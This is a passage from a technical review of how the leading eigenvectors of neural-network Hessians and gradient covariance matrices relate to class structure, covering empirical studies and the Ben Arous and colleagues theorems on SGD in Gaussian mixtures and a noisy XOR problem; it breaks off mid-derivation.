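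Finding eigenvectors takes a lot of computation, so for a wider range of cases they used the cosine between the gradient $\bar g$ and its product with the Hessian, $H\bar g$. Its average ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across networks with no hidden layer, networks with batch normalisation, a regression task, training with the Adam optimiser (which rescales each parameter's step), and training on random labels. They estimated that a random vector in the leading subspace would have a cosine of about 0.87.

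This shortcut is less conclusive than it looks. If the leading eigenvalues were all equal and the others zero, the cosine would equal the length of the gradient's projection onto the subspace divided by the gradient's full length, so 0.86 would put only 74% of the squared length inside the subspace. But they also computed this fraction directly for random labels and for Adam, and the gradient again moved into the leading subspace and stayed there.

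The argument also depends on the subspace staying stable. If it kept rotating, the weights could move through many more directions even if every gradient lay inside it. Gur-Ari and colleagues compared the subspace at one step with those at later steps. From about step 100, the ten leading directions overlapped substantially with their later counterparts, even over intervals much longer than 100 steps, while the next ten changed quickly. When they varied the number of directions from 2 to 20, stability held up to nine directions and then declined, which suggests that the relevant number is one less than the number of classes.

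From these two findings, they inferred that learning "may happen in a tiny, slowly-evolving subspace". They added that the leading eigenvalues are all positive, so the loss curves upwards in every direction within this subspace. That might help explain why gradient descent works so well on losses that are not convex overall.

They also offered a toy model, a two-class classifier with no hidden layer, in which all the examples of a class are identical. The loss then depends on only two combinations of the weights, so the gradient must lie in the plane spanned by the two Hessian eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues. With $k$ classes there are $k(k-1)$ directions that aren't flat, and training makes $k$ of them dominate. In simulations, the pattern still held with a small amount of variation within each class.

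Adding bias terms to the toy model makes the leading eigenvalues unequal, and the gradient then turns towards the eigenvector with the *smaller* eigenvalue. To first order, a step of gradient descent multiplies the gradient by $I-\eta H$, so the gradient shrinks fastest in the directions of strongest curvature. Applied to the whole parameter space, the same reasoning predicts that the gradient will leave the leading subspace and end up in the bulk, which conflicts with the view that training follows the leading directions. Gur-Ari and colleagues reply that the bulk in their model is exactly flat, so the gradient has no component there, and that the first-order formula may fail over many steps.

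In a real network the bulk is only approximately flat, so something probably has to keep renewing the gradient along the steep directions. Sagun and colleagues had already described a possible source. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with batches of 1,000, then switched to batches of 32. The loss jumped, and training later settled at a solution about one percentage point more accurate, with no loss barrier on the straight line between the two solutions. They thought the noisier gradients had made the weights fluctuate along the directions with large eigenvalues. If so, much of the gradient in the leading subspace could come from undoing these fluctuations. Gur-Ari and colleagues left the obvious test, training with only the projected gradient, to later work.

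### Comparing G and H directly

In 2019, Li and colleagues added the G-matrix to the argument. They treated SGD as a random process and repeated each synthetic experiment 10,000 times to report how the results were distributed across runs. The synthetic training sets had 100 points from two or ten Gaussian clusters. They also trained networks with three hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using two batch sizes for each. All the networks were fully connected.

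The leading subspaces of H and G also nearly coincided in the two-class problem, where they had two dimensions instead of ten. The eigenvalues of both matrices rose slightly at the start and then fell. G's usually fell faster, which produced the tenfold or greater difference between the two matrices' eigenvalues on the harder problems.

Li and colleagues concluded that SGD seems to be "picking up and using second order information of the loss", even though it computes only first derivatives. On this reading, the gradients of individual examples are largest in the shared subspace, and the loss also curves most sharply there.

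They rejected the Fisher information as an explanation, partly because a training set is finite and the network hasn't learned the true probabilities. They added that ReLU units have a kink where the second derivative doesn't exist.

If the Fisher identity were the reason the eigenvectors agree, the eigenvalues would agree too. The eigenvalues differ by a factor of ten or more, so something else must align the subspaces without matching their scales.

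Li and colleagues computed the Hessian of each layer separately on the ten Gaussian clusters to test whether both subspaces merely reflect the final layer, which has one output per class. The largest eigenvalues were of similar size in every layer. On clean labels, the final layer had the largest share of the leading eigenvectors, but with 15% random labels the layers ended up contributing almost equally.

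### Class averages as the source of the outliers

In *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, Papyan (2020) gave the most detailed account of where the outliers come from. He first confirmed the pattern that Sagun and colleagues had found in networks with thousands of parameters, using VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, the Hessian had about ten outliers, whether he computed it on training or test data.

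He subtracted one component of a matrix to see which features of the spectrum disappeared. Subtracting the Gauss-Newton part from the Hessian removed the outliers, and subtracting the remainder shrank the bulk considerably. The outliers therefore come from the Gauss-Newton part, which he broke down further.

For an example $i$ of class $c$, consider the gradient it would have if its label were $c'$. In the notation used earlier, this is $g_{i,c'}=J_i^\top(\mathbf p_i-e_{c'})$. The Gauss-Newton part is the average over examples of

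$$\sum_{c'}p_{i,c'}\,g_{i,c'}g_{i,c'}^\top,$$

so each hypothetical label counts in proportion to the probability the network gives it. Papyan then averaged these gradients in stages. Averaging over the examples of class $c$ with hypothetical label $c'$ gives one "cross-class mean" for each pair of classes. Averaging those over the wrong labels gives one class mean for each of the $C$ classes. The Gauss-Newton part splits exactly into four pieces, much as an analysis of variance splits the variation in a set of measurements. He subtracted each piece in turn for VGG11 on a subset of CIFAR-10.

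| Piece of the Gauss-Newton part | What disappeared when Papyan subtracted it |
|---|---|
| Class means | The $C$ outliers |
| Cross-class means, relative to their class mean | A small group of about $C^2$ eigenvalues, visible on a logarithmic scale |
| Individual gradients, relative to their cross-class mean | The main bulk |
| Class averages of the gradients for the true label | Nothing visible |

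A small calculation shows why averaging over examples produces outlier eigenvalues. Suppose a class has 100 examples, and each gradient is the sum of a unit vector shared by the class and a unit vector of its own. Suppose also that all these vectors are perpendicular to one another. The second-moment matrix of the 100 gradients then has one eigenvalue of 1.01 and 99 eigenvalues of 0.01. The shared and individual parts of each gradient are equally large, but the shared parts add up along one direction while the individual parts are spread over 100 directions.

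Papyan's account is about H, but it also suggests why G should have the same leading subspace. Because $\sum_{c'}p_{i,c'}(\mathbf p_i-e_{c'})=0$, the hypothetical gradients of an example satisfy

$$p_{i,c}\,g_{i,c}=-\sum_{c'\neq c}p_{i,c'}\,g_{i,c'}.$$

The left side is the example's real gradient times the probability of its true label. The right side contains the terms that go into Papyan's class mean, with a minus sign. So each of his class means points exactly opposite to a weighted average of the real gradients in that class.

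If the network gives nearly all the true labels a probability close to 1, that weighted average is close to the ordinary average gradient $m_c$. With classes of equal size, the contributions of the class means to the two matrices are then

$$\text{in }G:\ \frac1C\sum_c m_cm_c^\top,\qquad \text{in the Gauss-Newton part}:\ \approx\frac1C\sum_c\frac{1}{\varepsilon_c}\,m_cm_c^\top,$$

where $\varepsilon_c$ is the average probability given to wrong labels on examples of class $c$. The same vectors $m_c$ appear in both, so the two contributions have the same span. But if $\varepsilon_c$ is 0.05 for every class, the eigenvalues are twenty times larger in the Gauss-Newton part, and the ratio grows as the fit improves. This is the combination that Li and colleagues observed. The class averages also sum to roughly zero when the overall gradient is small, so ten of them span about nine dimensions, which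 fits the decline in stability after nine.

The derivation has two weak points. It requires differences between classes to dominate variation within classes in both matrices. It also requires confident mistakes to be rare, because an example whose true label gets a low probability counts fully in $m_c$ but hardly at all in the weighted average.

This is probably the best argument for the view, since it links the leading directions to gradients shared across a whole class rather than to the fitting of single examples. Papyan also calls the outliers fundamental for predicting how well a network generalises. He bases this on the findings that the ratio of outliers to bulk predicts the error rate of logistic regression on Gaussian clusters, and that in deep networks the class means of the activations separate from the bulk layer by layer. Neither finding tests whether the outliers of a deep network's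 Hessian predict its test error. The ten outliers that Gur-Ari and colleagues found after shuffling the MNIST labels count against a simple link between outliers and generalisation, because a network trained on shuffled labels cannot generalise.

### Leading subspaces that recur across networks

If the data determine the leading directions, separately trained networks should have similar ones. *Dissecting Hessian* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this one layer at a time, training five copies of each of several image classifiers from different random starting weights. The final weights of such copies are usually almost perpendicular, but the leading subspaces of their layer Hessians overlapped strongly.

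This looks like good news for the view until one asks which dimension gives the largest overlap. It was the number of outputs of the layer, such as 120 for one layer of the small network LeNet5, and not the number of classes. Wu and colleagues explain this through the structure of a layer's Hessian, which for a single example is

$$M\otimes xx^\top.$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $M$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, and the Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of $M$ by the whole matrix $xx^\top$. They conjecture that one can average the two factors separately, and their measurements support this for the leading eigenvectors.

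The inputs to most layers come from ReLU units, so they can't be negative. Their mean is therefore large compared with their variation, and the average of $xx^\top$ has one dominant eigenvector, almost parallel to the mean input. Moving along a leading eigenvector of the layer's Hessian changes the weights into some combination of output units, in proportion to the mean input. If there are as many leading eigenvectors as outputs, they cover every combination of output units, so the subspace they span depends only on the mean input. Mean inputs with no negative entries point in broadly similar directions, so the leading subspaces of two networks with such inputs overlap.

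On this explanation, much of the agreement between networks comes from their ReLU units and is little evidence of what the networks learned. The overlap was weaker with batch normalisation, which removes the mean, but the simple explanation doesn't hold for the early layers of deeper networks.

Wu and colleagues also proved that in a wide two-layer network with Gaussian inputs, the average of $M$ for the first layer has approximately rank $C-1$ at random initialisation. In a layer trained on random labels, they found no gap in the spectrum near the number of classes, although Gur-Ari and colleagues had found ten large eigenvalues in the full Hessian of a network trained on random labels. A similar count of outliers can therefore appear before training, and the count for one layer can differ from the count for the whole network.

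### Is there a clear cut-off?

Talk of a leading subspace assumes that the spectrum has a natural place to stop. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, challenged this for the gradient covariance. In small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found that the eigenvalues roughly follow a power law,

$$\lambda_k=\lambda_1k^{-s},$$

with $s$ between about 0.9 and 1.4. The power law held before and after training and with random labels. The Hessian followed one only after training.

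A pure power law has no boundary at the number of classes. With exponent $s=1.3$ and 1,000 eigenvalues, the first ten would account for 65% of the total and the first twenty for 74%, so one could call either set the leading subspace.

However, Xie and colleagues also found that a few eigenvalues, usually one fewer than the number of classes, often stood well above the power law. With ten classes, the ninth eigenvalue could be ten times the tenth. The count didn't change when they gave a network 100 outputs for a ten-class problem, so it depends on the classes in the data. Their statistical test could hardly have detected these outliers. It rejects a power law if the observed and fitted distributions differ by more than 0.043, the threshold for about 1,000 eigenvalues, and nine eigenvalues out of 1,000 can shift the distribution by only about 0.009. The power law therefore describes the bulk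 of the eigenvalues and is compatible with a clear cut-off between the bulk and the outliers.

Xie and colleagues suggest that the power law explains why the leading directions are stable. A disturbance to a matrix rotates an eigenvector less when its eigenvalue is far from the others. With $s=1$, the gap after the $k$-th eigenvalue is $\lambda_1/(k(k+1))$, which is half of $\lambda_1$ after the first but only 1/110 after the tenth. Stability would then decline gradually, whatever the number of classes. Gur-Ari and colleagues saw a kink at nine and individual eigenvectors rotating quickly inside a stable subspace. Both observations fit a single large gap after the outliers better than a series of shrinking gaps.

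The gap is clearer in some networks than in others. Xie and colleagues found that batch normalisation makes the outliers less distinct, and Liao and Kyrillidis's later observations agree. The number of outliers can also depend on the rule used to find the cut-off. Sagun and colleagues compared three rules: the largest difference between neighbouring eigenvalues, the largest ratio between them, and a visual bend in the plot. For a ReLU network trained with full-batch gradient descent on data with 20 clusters, the largest difference gave 4 outliers and the other two rules gave 21. With 10 clusters and tanh units, the first two rules gave 2 and 4, and Sagun and colleagues could find no bend.

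*Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (2026) lists several reasons to expect power laws in machine learning, including the statistics of natural images and the mathematics of very wide ReLU networks. Image statistics can't be the only cause, since Xie and colleagues also found a power law with a data set of ten input features and no images. The cut-off is a more practical problem in language models, because the "tiny" subspace might need thousands of directions if the size of the head depends on the vocabulary, as Meterez and colleagues found.

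### More than a thousand eigenvectors

Most of these studies covered ten or twenty eigenvectors, partly because the usual Lanczos method has to multiply the Hessian by one vector after another. Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues multiplied it by many random vectors in parallel and reconstructed the leading eigenvectors from the results (*Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods*, 2025). This gave them over 1,000 eigenvectors for networks with more than 10 million parameters. The largest network was a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million parameters, trained on ImageNet.

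They first checked the stability claim in a network with 7,030 parameters, small enough to compute the whole Hessian every five steps. The Hessian's leading subspace settled early in training, as Gur-Ari and colleagues had reported.

An experiment on the larger networks tested whether the leading directions involve particular weights. It compared the subspace of the $k$ leading eigenvectors with the subspace in which only the $k$ largest weights can change. The overlap was well above chance in every network, and on ImageNet it reached about 1,000 times the chance level. Two unrelated subspaces have an expected overlap of $k$ divided by the number of parameters, which is 0.00013 for 1,500 directions in the ResNet-18, so 1,000 times chance is still only about 0.13.

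The result is consistent with the view, because weights that training has moved a long way may end up large. But weights can also be large because they started that way, and the overlap doesn't distinguish between the two. The ImageNet measurements come from the first 8,000 steps, less than one pass through the data, when the network was 17% accurate. Gur-Ari and colleagues' argument depends on how much of the gradient lies in these larger subspaces, which Fernandez and colleagues did not measure.

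## Why the two matrices agree on Gaussian mixtures

Experiments can show that G and H share leading directions in a particular network, but not whether this had to happen. Ben Arous and colleagues studied a problem simple enough to solve, in which a single-layer classifier learns to tell apart clusters of Gaussian points. They proved that the leading subspaces of both matrices nearly coincide with the span of the cluster centres, and that training moves the weights into that span.

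### The mixture and the classifier

There are $k$ classes. Class $c$ has a mean $\mu_c$, a vector of length 1 in $d$-dimensional space, and the means are linearly independent, so none of them is a weighted sum of the others. To generate an example, one picks class $l$ with probability $\omega_l$ and adds Gaussian noise to its mean:

$$x=\mu_l+z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I/\lambda).$$

The *signal-to-noise parameter* $\lambda$ is the inverse variance of the noise in each direction, so a larger $\lambda$ means tighter clusters. We write $\beta$ for the strength of the weight penalty, which many machine-learning papers call $\lambda$.

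With $d=1000$ and $\lambda=10$, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.32 in any one direction, but its typical length over all thousand directions is 10, ten times the length of a class mean. The classes are still distinguishable because they differ in only a few directions, and there is little noise in those.

The classifier has one weight vector $w_c$ per class, and its logit for class $c$ is $w_c\cdot x$. Softmax turns the logits into predicted probabilities $p_c(x)$. With $y_c$ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, the cross-entropy loss is

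$$\ell=-\sum_c y_c\,w_c\cdot x+\log\sum_c e^{w_c\cdot x}.$$

This is logistic regression with $k$ classes and $kd$ parameters. The training method is *online* SGD, in which every step uses a new example and no example returns:

$$w_c\leftarrow w_c-\eta\,(\nabla_{w_c}\ell+\beta w_c).$$

The weights start as random vectors of length about 1, and the learning rate $\eta$ is at most of order $1/d$. The penalty stops the weights from growing without limit. Ben Arous and colleagues compute G and H from a separate test set and leave the penalty out of both. Including the penalty would raise all the eigenvalues of H by the same amount without changing its eigenvectors.

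### Two weighted averages of the same outer products

The gradient of the loss with respect to $w_c$ is $(p_c(x)-y_c)\,x$. Both matrices split into $d\times d$ blocks, one for each pair of weight vectors. The diagonal blocks for class $c$ describe what happens when only $w_c$ moves. With unlimited test data they are

$$H_{cc}=\mathbb E\big[p_c(1-p_c)\,xx^\top\big],\qquad G_{cc}=\mathbb E\big[(y_c-p_c)^2\,xx^\top\big].$$

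These weights are the same as in binary logistic regression, where three inputs at right angles to each other were enough to make the leading eigenvectors of G and H perpendicular. The outcome differs here because all the inputs lie around $k$ means.

To see why, let $f(x)$ be either of the two scalar weights and consider only the examples of class $l$. Multiplying out $(\mu_l+z)(\mu_l+z)^\top$ gives

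$$\mathbb E[f\,xx^\top]=\mathbb E[f]\,\mu_l\mu_l^\top+\mathbb E[fz]\,\mu_l^\top+\mu_l\,\mathbb E[fz]^\top+\mathbb E[f\,zz^\top].$$

The terms containing $z$ look awkward, because $f$ itself depends on the noise. A standard identity for Gaussian variables, *integration by parts*, removes the difficulty:

$$\mathbb E[f(z)\,z]=\frac1\lambda\,\mathbb E[\nabla f(z)].$$

If $f$ were constant, $fz$ would average to zero. It has a non-zero average only to the extent that $f$ changes with $z$, and noise of variance $1/\lambda$ can't change $f$ much. Using the identity once on the middle terms and twice on the last one gives

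$$\mathbb E[f\,xx^\top]=\mathbb E[f]\Big(\mu_l\mu_l^\top+\frac1\lambda I\Big)+\frac1\lambda\Big(\mathbb E[\nabla f]\,\mu_l^\top+\mu_l\,\mathbb E[\nabla f]^\top\Big)+\frac1{\lambda^2}\,\mathbb E[\nabla^2 f].$$

This is the complete large-$\lambda$ expansion. The term $\mathbb E[f]\,\mu_l\mu_l^\top$ remains as $\lambda$ grows, and all other terms are at most of order $1/\lambda$. The identity term adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so it doesn't change the eigenvectors. The remaining corrections involve only the means and the weight vectors, because $f$ depends on the noise only through the logits.

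Adding up the classes, and writing $\mathbb E_l$ for the average over examples of class $l$,

$$H_{cc}=\sum_l\omega_l\,\mathbb E_l[p_c(1-p_c)]\,\mu_l\mu_l^\top+O(1/\lambda),$$

$$G_{cc}=\omega_c\,\mathbb E_c[(1-p_c)^2]\,\mu_c\mu_c^\top+\sum_{l\neq c}\omega_l\,\mathbb E_l[p_c^2]\,\mu_l\mu_l^\top+O(1/\lambda).$$

Every coefficient is positive as long as the weights are finite. Each block therefore has $k$ eigenvalues that don't vanish as $\lambda$ grows, and their eigenvectors nearly span the means. The coefficients differ between G and H, but they affect only the sizes of the eigenvalues and the order of the directions within the span. The weight penalty also bounds the weights, which keeps the predictions away from certainty and the coefficients away from zero.

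The argument works for any positive $f$, including $f=1$. In that case the matrix is the average of $xx^\top$, and its $k$ leading eigenvectors span the means exactly. G and H agree in this problem because both get their leading subspace from the inputs. One could therefore compute this subspace from the raw data before training, without a classifier or labels. The harder part of the result is that the weights end up in that subspace. G and H can provide information beyond the raw data only by ranking the directions within it.

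### The theorems

Theorem 2.3 of Ben Arous and colleagues is the main alignment result. It requires $\lambda$ to exceed some threshold $\lambda_0$ and the number of test examples to exceed some multiple $\alpha_0$ of the dimension $d$. Given a tolerance $\varepsilon$, after a number of steps of order $d$, every weight vector $w_c$ has an alignment of at least $1-O(\varepsilon+1/\lambda)$ with the leading $k$-dimensional subspaces of both $H_{cc}$ and $G_{cc}$. This stays true for the rest of the run, with probability approaching 1 as $d$ grows.

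Theorem 2.4 shows that, under the same conditions, the weight vectors and all the blocks of both matrices, including the off-diagonal ones, lie in the span of the class means up to the same error. This shared span is why the weights and the eigenvectors match.

Theorem 2.5 also assumes that the means are orthonormal and the classes are equally common. The top eigenvector of both $H_{cc}$ and $G_{cc}$ is then close to $\mu_c$, the mean of the class that $w_c$ has to detect. If each eigenvector's sign is chosen so that it points the same way as its mean, $w_c$ has a clearly positive inner product with the top eigenvector and clearly negative ones with the next $k-1$. The same three theorems appear in a conference version, *High-Dimensional SGD Aligns with Emerging Outlier Eigenspaces* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues, 2024).

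The theorems describe where the weights end up. They don't imply that each update lies in the leading subspace, and in this problem most of each update lies outside it. The gradient from a single example is a multiple of its input $x$, which is mostly noise. With ten classes, $d=1000$ and $\lambda=10$, an input's typical alignment with the span of the means is only about 0.14. The earlier zigzag example was the reverse, since nearly every update lay along the steep axis while the weights moved along the flat one. Gur-Ari and colleagues measured the gradient over the whole training set, which averages out most of the noise from single examples.

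In their simulation, Ben Arous and colleagues used those same values with $\beta=0.01$ and $\eta=1/d$. The weights started with an alignment of roughly 0.1, since that is about the alignment of a random vector with a ten-dimensional subspace of a thousand-dimensional space. All ten weight vectors then rapidly reached an alignment of nearly 1 with the leading subspaces of their own blocks, for both H and G. The ten leading eigenvalues of the Hessian block for class 1 stayed separate from the bulk throughout, and the one corresponding to $\mu_1$ separated from the other nine soon after the start. Computing the matrices from training examples gave much the same plots.

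The simulation matters more than usual here because the theorems don't give values for $\lambda_0$, $\alpha_0$ or the constant in front of $1/\lambda$, so they don't guarantee high alignment at $\lambda=10$. Ben Arous and colleagues explain in *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* that the earlier proof needed small noise and many samples so that it could treat the real problem as a small perturbation of a simpler one.

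### How the proof works

The proof starts from the *population* matrices, the ones that unlimited test data would give. The expansion above shows that, for any bounded weights, each matrix equals a part spanned by the means plus corrections of order $1/\lambda$.

The next step is to follow the weights during training. There are $kd$ of them, or 10,000 in the simulation, but the predictions depend on far fewer numbers. These *summary statistics* are the inner products $w_a\cdot\mu_b$, together with the inner products between the parts of the weight vectors that lie outside the span of the means. With ten classes there are 155 of them. As $d$ grows, with $\eta$ shrinking like $1/d$, their random fluctuations disappear and they follow a fixed set of differential equations. Without noise in the data, those equations amount to

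$$\frac{dw_c}{dt}=\sum_l\omega_l\big(\mathbf 1[l=c]-p_c(\mu_l)\big)\mu_l-\beta w_c,$$

where $\mathbf 1[l=c]$ is 1 if $l=c$ and 0 otherwise, and one unit of time is $1/\eta$ steps.

The sum always lies in the span of the means. Only the penalty acts on the part of $w_c$ outside the span, so that part shrinks like $e^{-\beta t}$. The part inside the span can't stay at zero. If $w_c$ were perpendicular to every mean, the sum would still push it back into the span, because linearly independent means can't cancel each other out. The equations also describe descent on an energy function, so the weights can't cycle. For finite $\lambda$, the drift changes only by an amount of order $1/\lambda$, so the weights stay near the noise-free path.

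The penalty acts slowly, however. In the noise-free equations with $\beta=0.01$, the part outside the span takes 69 units of time to halve, or 69,000 steps at $\eta=1/1000$. If the alignment rises faster than that, it's mainly because the part inside the span is growing.

The weights need on the order of $d$ steps to average out the noise in the examples. The noise in the average of $m$ examples from one class has a typical length of $\sqrt{d/(\lambda m)}$. With $d=1000$ and $\lambda=10$, it takes 100 examples to reduce this to the length of the mean and 10,000 to reduce it to a tenth of that. A learning rate of order $1/d$ makes the weights an average over on the order of $d$ examples.

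The rest of the argument replaces the population matrices with ones computed from a finite test set. Ben Arous and colleagues bound the probability that the two differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in any direction. The bound becomes small once the number of test examples per dimension exceeds a constant times $1/\varepsilon^2$. Because the test examples are independent of the training run, the bound can be applied separately at each training step.

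That last step fails if the matrices are computed from the training examples, because the weights then depend on the same data. We can fix this by proving that the matrices are accurate simultaneously for all weights in a large ball. This requires on the order of $d\log d$ examples instead of $d$, and the paper leaves open whether the extra logarithmic factor can be removed.

### Ten classes at the start of training

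Theorem 2.5 describes G and H after some training. At the start of training, the block formulas are simple enough to work out by hand. The following example uses those formulas and is not from the published work. With ten equally common classes whose means are orthonormal, all weights set to zero, and no noise, every predicted probability is 0.1.

In the Hessian block for class $c$, each mean has the coefficient $0.1\times0.1\times0.9=0.009$. In the G block, the class's own mean has the coefficient $0.1\times0.9^2=0.081$, and each of the other nine has $0.1\times0.1^2=0.001$. Since the means are orthonormal, these coefficients are the eigenvalues.

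The first step of gradient descent on the full loss moves $w_c$ in the direction

$$0.09\,\mu_c-0.01\sum_{l\neq c}\mu_l.$$

Its length is $\sqrt{0.09^2+9\times0.01^2}=0.095$, so it has a cosine of about 0.95 with $\mu_c$ and about $-0.11$ with each of the other means.

The learned direction, $\mu_c$, lies in the ten-dimensional leading subspace of both matrices. It is the top eigenvector of G, with an eigenvalue 81 times as large as the next. In the Hessian block, however, all ten leading eigenvalues are equal, so any direction in that subspace is a top eigenvector.

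In this symmetric case, the errors on the nine other classes stay equal to each other, so every later step points along the same line as the first, and the final $w_c$ still has a cosine of 0.95 with $\mu_c$. The leading eigenvector of $G_{cc}$ at the start therefore predicts the direction of the final weights, while $H_{cc}$ only narrows it down to a ten-dimensional subspace.

The Hessian agrees more closely with the G-matrix as the classifier improves. With $\beta=0.01$ and no noise, training ends with a predicted probability of $q=0.72$ for the true class at each mean.

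| $q$ | $H_{cc}$, own mean | $H_{cc}$, each other mean | $G_{cc}$, own mean | $G_{cc}$, each other mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (start) | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.081 | 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.0052 | 0.025 | 0.0003 |
| 0.72 (end) | 0.020 | 0.0030 | 0.0078 | 0.0001 |

By the end, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian block is almost seven times the next, which matches the separation in the simulation. The ratio in G stays at 81 throughout, while G as a whole shrinks.

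G has this advantage because it uses the labels. If we instead assign the ten labels uniformly at random, every coefficient in G, including the own-mean coefficient, becomes $0.1\times0.09=0.009$, so $G_{cc}$ equals $H_{cc}$. This follows from the Fisher identity, because an untrained classifier also gives each label equal probability. The average gradient is now zero, so there is nothing to learn, but both matrices still have ten outliers spanning the means, as they did with the true labels.

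Noise makes G's outliers harder to see. At zero weights, it adds $0.09/\lambda$ to every eigenvalue of both blocks, which is 0.009 when $\lambda=10$. The Hessian block then has ten eigenvalues of 0.018 above a bulk at 0.009. The G block has one eigenvalue of 0.090, but the eigenvalues for the other nine means are only 0.010, barely above the bulk. A finite test set spreads out the bulk and could easily hide these nine. In *Local geometry*, Ben Arous and colleagues calculate when each outlier emerges from the bulk.

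The alignment measured in the simulation wouldn't reveal such a loss. If only $\mu_c$ remained an outlier of $G_{cc}$, and the other nine leading eigenvectors were pure noise, a weight vector inside the span would still have an alignment of about 0.95 with the leading subspace. An alignment close to 1 is therefore good evidence that the leading subspace of G contains the main learned direction, but weaker evidence that it contains all ten.

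### The same example without the blocks

The theorems treat each class separately, but the experiments on image classifiers used the whole matrices. We can also compute the whole matrices in the noise-free ten-class example.

All the examples of a class are now identical, so there are only ten different gradients, which are perpendicular because the means are. At zero weights, G therefore has ten non-zero eigenvalues, all equal to 0.09. The full Hessian has ninety, all equal to 0.01, because each of the ten means can combine with nine independent ways of changing the logits. There are nine because raising all ten logits equally doesn't affect the softmax. So at the start the leading subspaces of the full matrices have different dimensions, although the one for G lies inside the one for H.

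As $q$ rises, the ninety eigenvalues of H split into two groups:

$$\frac{q(1-q)}9\ \text{ (ten of them)},\qquad \frac{1-q}{90}\ \text{ (eighty of them)}.$$

The larger group is $10q$ times the size of the smaller, so it leads when $q$ exceeds 0.1. Its ten eigenvectors span the same subspace as the ten gradients. The ten leading directions of H and G therefore coincide from the first step onwards, and the full weight vector lies in their span. Gur-Ari and colleagues described this pattern in their toy model.

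The eigenvalues of G are $(1-q)^2/9$, so the eigenvalues of H are larger by a factor of $q/(1-q)$, which is 19 at $q=0.95$. The mismatch in scale that Li and colleagues found in trained networks therefore appears even in a very simple classifier.

### What the theorems leave out

Real data aren't Gaussian, but Ben Arous and colleagues note that their analysis of the training path depends heavily on the noise being Gaussian and equally strong in all directions. They leave other distributions open. *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) covers some of these by replacing the Gaussian noise with independent non-Gaussian noise in each coordinate, while keeping the class means, class proportions and covariance the same. In the high-dimensional limit, the summary statistics follow the same path as with Gaussian noise. This is because training depends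 on the data only through projections onto a few directions, and a projection that mixes many independent coordinates is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem, though a projection onto a single coordinate axis gets no such averaging. However, the small random fluctuations around points where the path comes to rest generally do depend on the type of noise.

Noise that is stronger in some directions than in others is a more serious problem, because it can make the conclusion false as well as invalidate the proof. In the example with ten classes at zero weights, adding noise of variance 1 along a single direction $u$ perpendicular to all the means gives both blocks an eigenvalue of 0.09 along $u$. The eigenvalues along the means are at most 0.009 in H and 0.081 in G, so $u$ is the top eigenvector of both matrices. But $u$ carries no information about the class, the average gradient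 has no component along it, and the classifier never learns it. With ten such directions, the leading ten-dimensional subspaces of G and H would be identical and contain none of the class means.

This seems to me the most important limit on what the agreement can show, because natural images vary a lot in ways unrelated to their labels.

Agreement between G and H is evidence about learning only if the inputs vary most along the directions that separate the classes.

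The theorems also don't cover repeated passes over the data. Even the version that computes the matrices from training examples uses each example for only one step. If there are fewer examples than input dimensions, a classifier that sees the same examples many times can fit their individual noise, whatever the labels. The noise then no longer averages out of the weights, and part of each weight vector can end up outside the span of the means. Image classifiers usually train for many passes, so the single-pass setting differs from that of the networks in the earlier experiments.

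The number of classes has to stay fixed while the dimension grows. This assumption fits a ten-class image problem better than a language model, where each of the thousands of tokens in the vocabulary acts as a class.

Finally, a single layer avoids two complications of deep networks. Its logits are linear in the weights, so H has no residual-weighted remainder that could weaken the agreement between the matrices. Its inputs also stay fixed during training, whereas the inputs to later layers of a deep network change as the layers below them learn. Ben Arous and colleagues note that researchers sometimes use this mixture as a toy model of a deep network's last layer, assuming that the layers below have already sorted the examples into separable clusters. They also proved a version of the result for a two-layer network on one particular problem, in which the first layer has to learn those clusters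 itself.

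## Two-layer networks, strong weight penalties and large width

A two-layer network has to learn useful features in its hidden layer, whereas a single-layer classifier uses its inputs as given. It's less obvious that G and H should agree while the network is learning these features. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that they do for a noisy version of XOR, the textbook example of a problem that no linear classifier can solve.

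### A problem that needs a hidden layer

The data form four equally common Gaussian clusters centred at $\mu$, $-\mu$, $\nu$ and $-\nu$, where $\mu$ and $\nu$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The noise again has variance $1/\lambda$ in every direction. Examples from the clusters at $\pm\mu$ have label 1 and those at $\pm\nu$ have label 0. The average input is the origin for both labels, so no straight boundary separates them.

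The network has $K$ hidden units. Unit $i$ has a weight vector $W_i$ in the first layer and a single weight $v_i$ in the second, and the network predicts label 1 with probability

$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^K v_i\,[W_i\cdot x]_+\Big),\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac1{1+e^{-s}}.$$

The bracket $[s]_+$ is the ReLU function, which equals $s$ when $s$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The best possible classifier needs at least four hidden units.

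Theorem 2.6 holds for small noise, a weight penalty $\beta$ below $1/8$ and a learning rate of order $1/d$ or less. After a number of steps of order $d$, each $W_i$ has an alignment close to 1 with the two leading eigenvectors of its own block of H, and of G. The vector $v$ has an alignment close to 1 with the four leading eigenvectors of the second-layer block of each matrix. By Theorem 2.7, these eigenvectors span the same subspace as $\mu$ and $\nu$ in the first layer. In the second layer, they span the same subspace as the four vectors $a_\vartheta=[W\vartheta]_+$, which are the hidden layer's responses to the four cluster centres $\vartheta$.

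The error in both theorems is of order $1/\sqrt\lambda$ instead of $1/\lambda$. At $\lambda=10$, $1/\sqrt\lambda$ is about 0.32, and the theorems don't specify the constant that multiplies it, so the evidence at realistic noise levels again comes from simulation. Ben Arous and colleagues show the alignment in both layers for $d=1000$, $\lambda=10$ and $K=20$. The first-layer result is more impressive, because a random vector would have an alignment of about 0.04 with a two-dimensional subspace of a 1000-dimensional space. In the second layer the corresponding figure is about 0.45, and with four hidden units any vector would satisfy the second-layer claim.

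The reason for the agreement is much the same as in the single-layer case. With little noise, the second-layer blocks are

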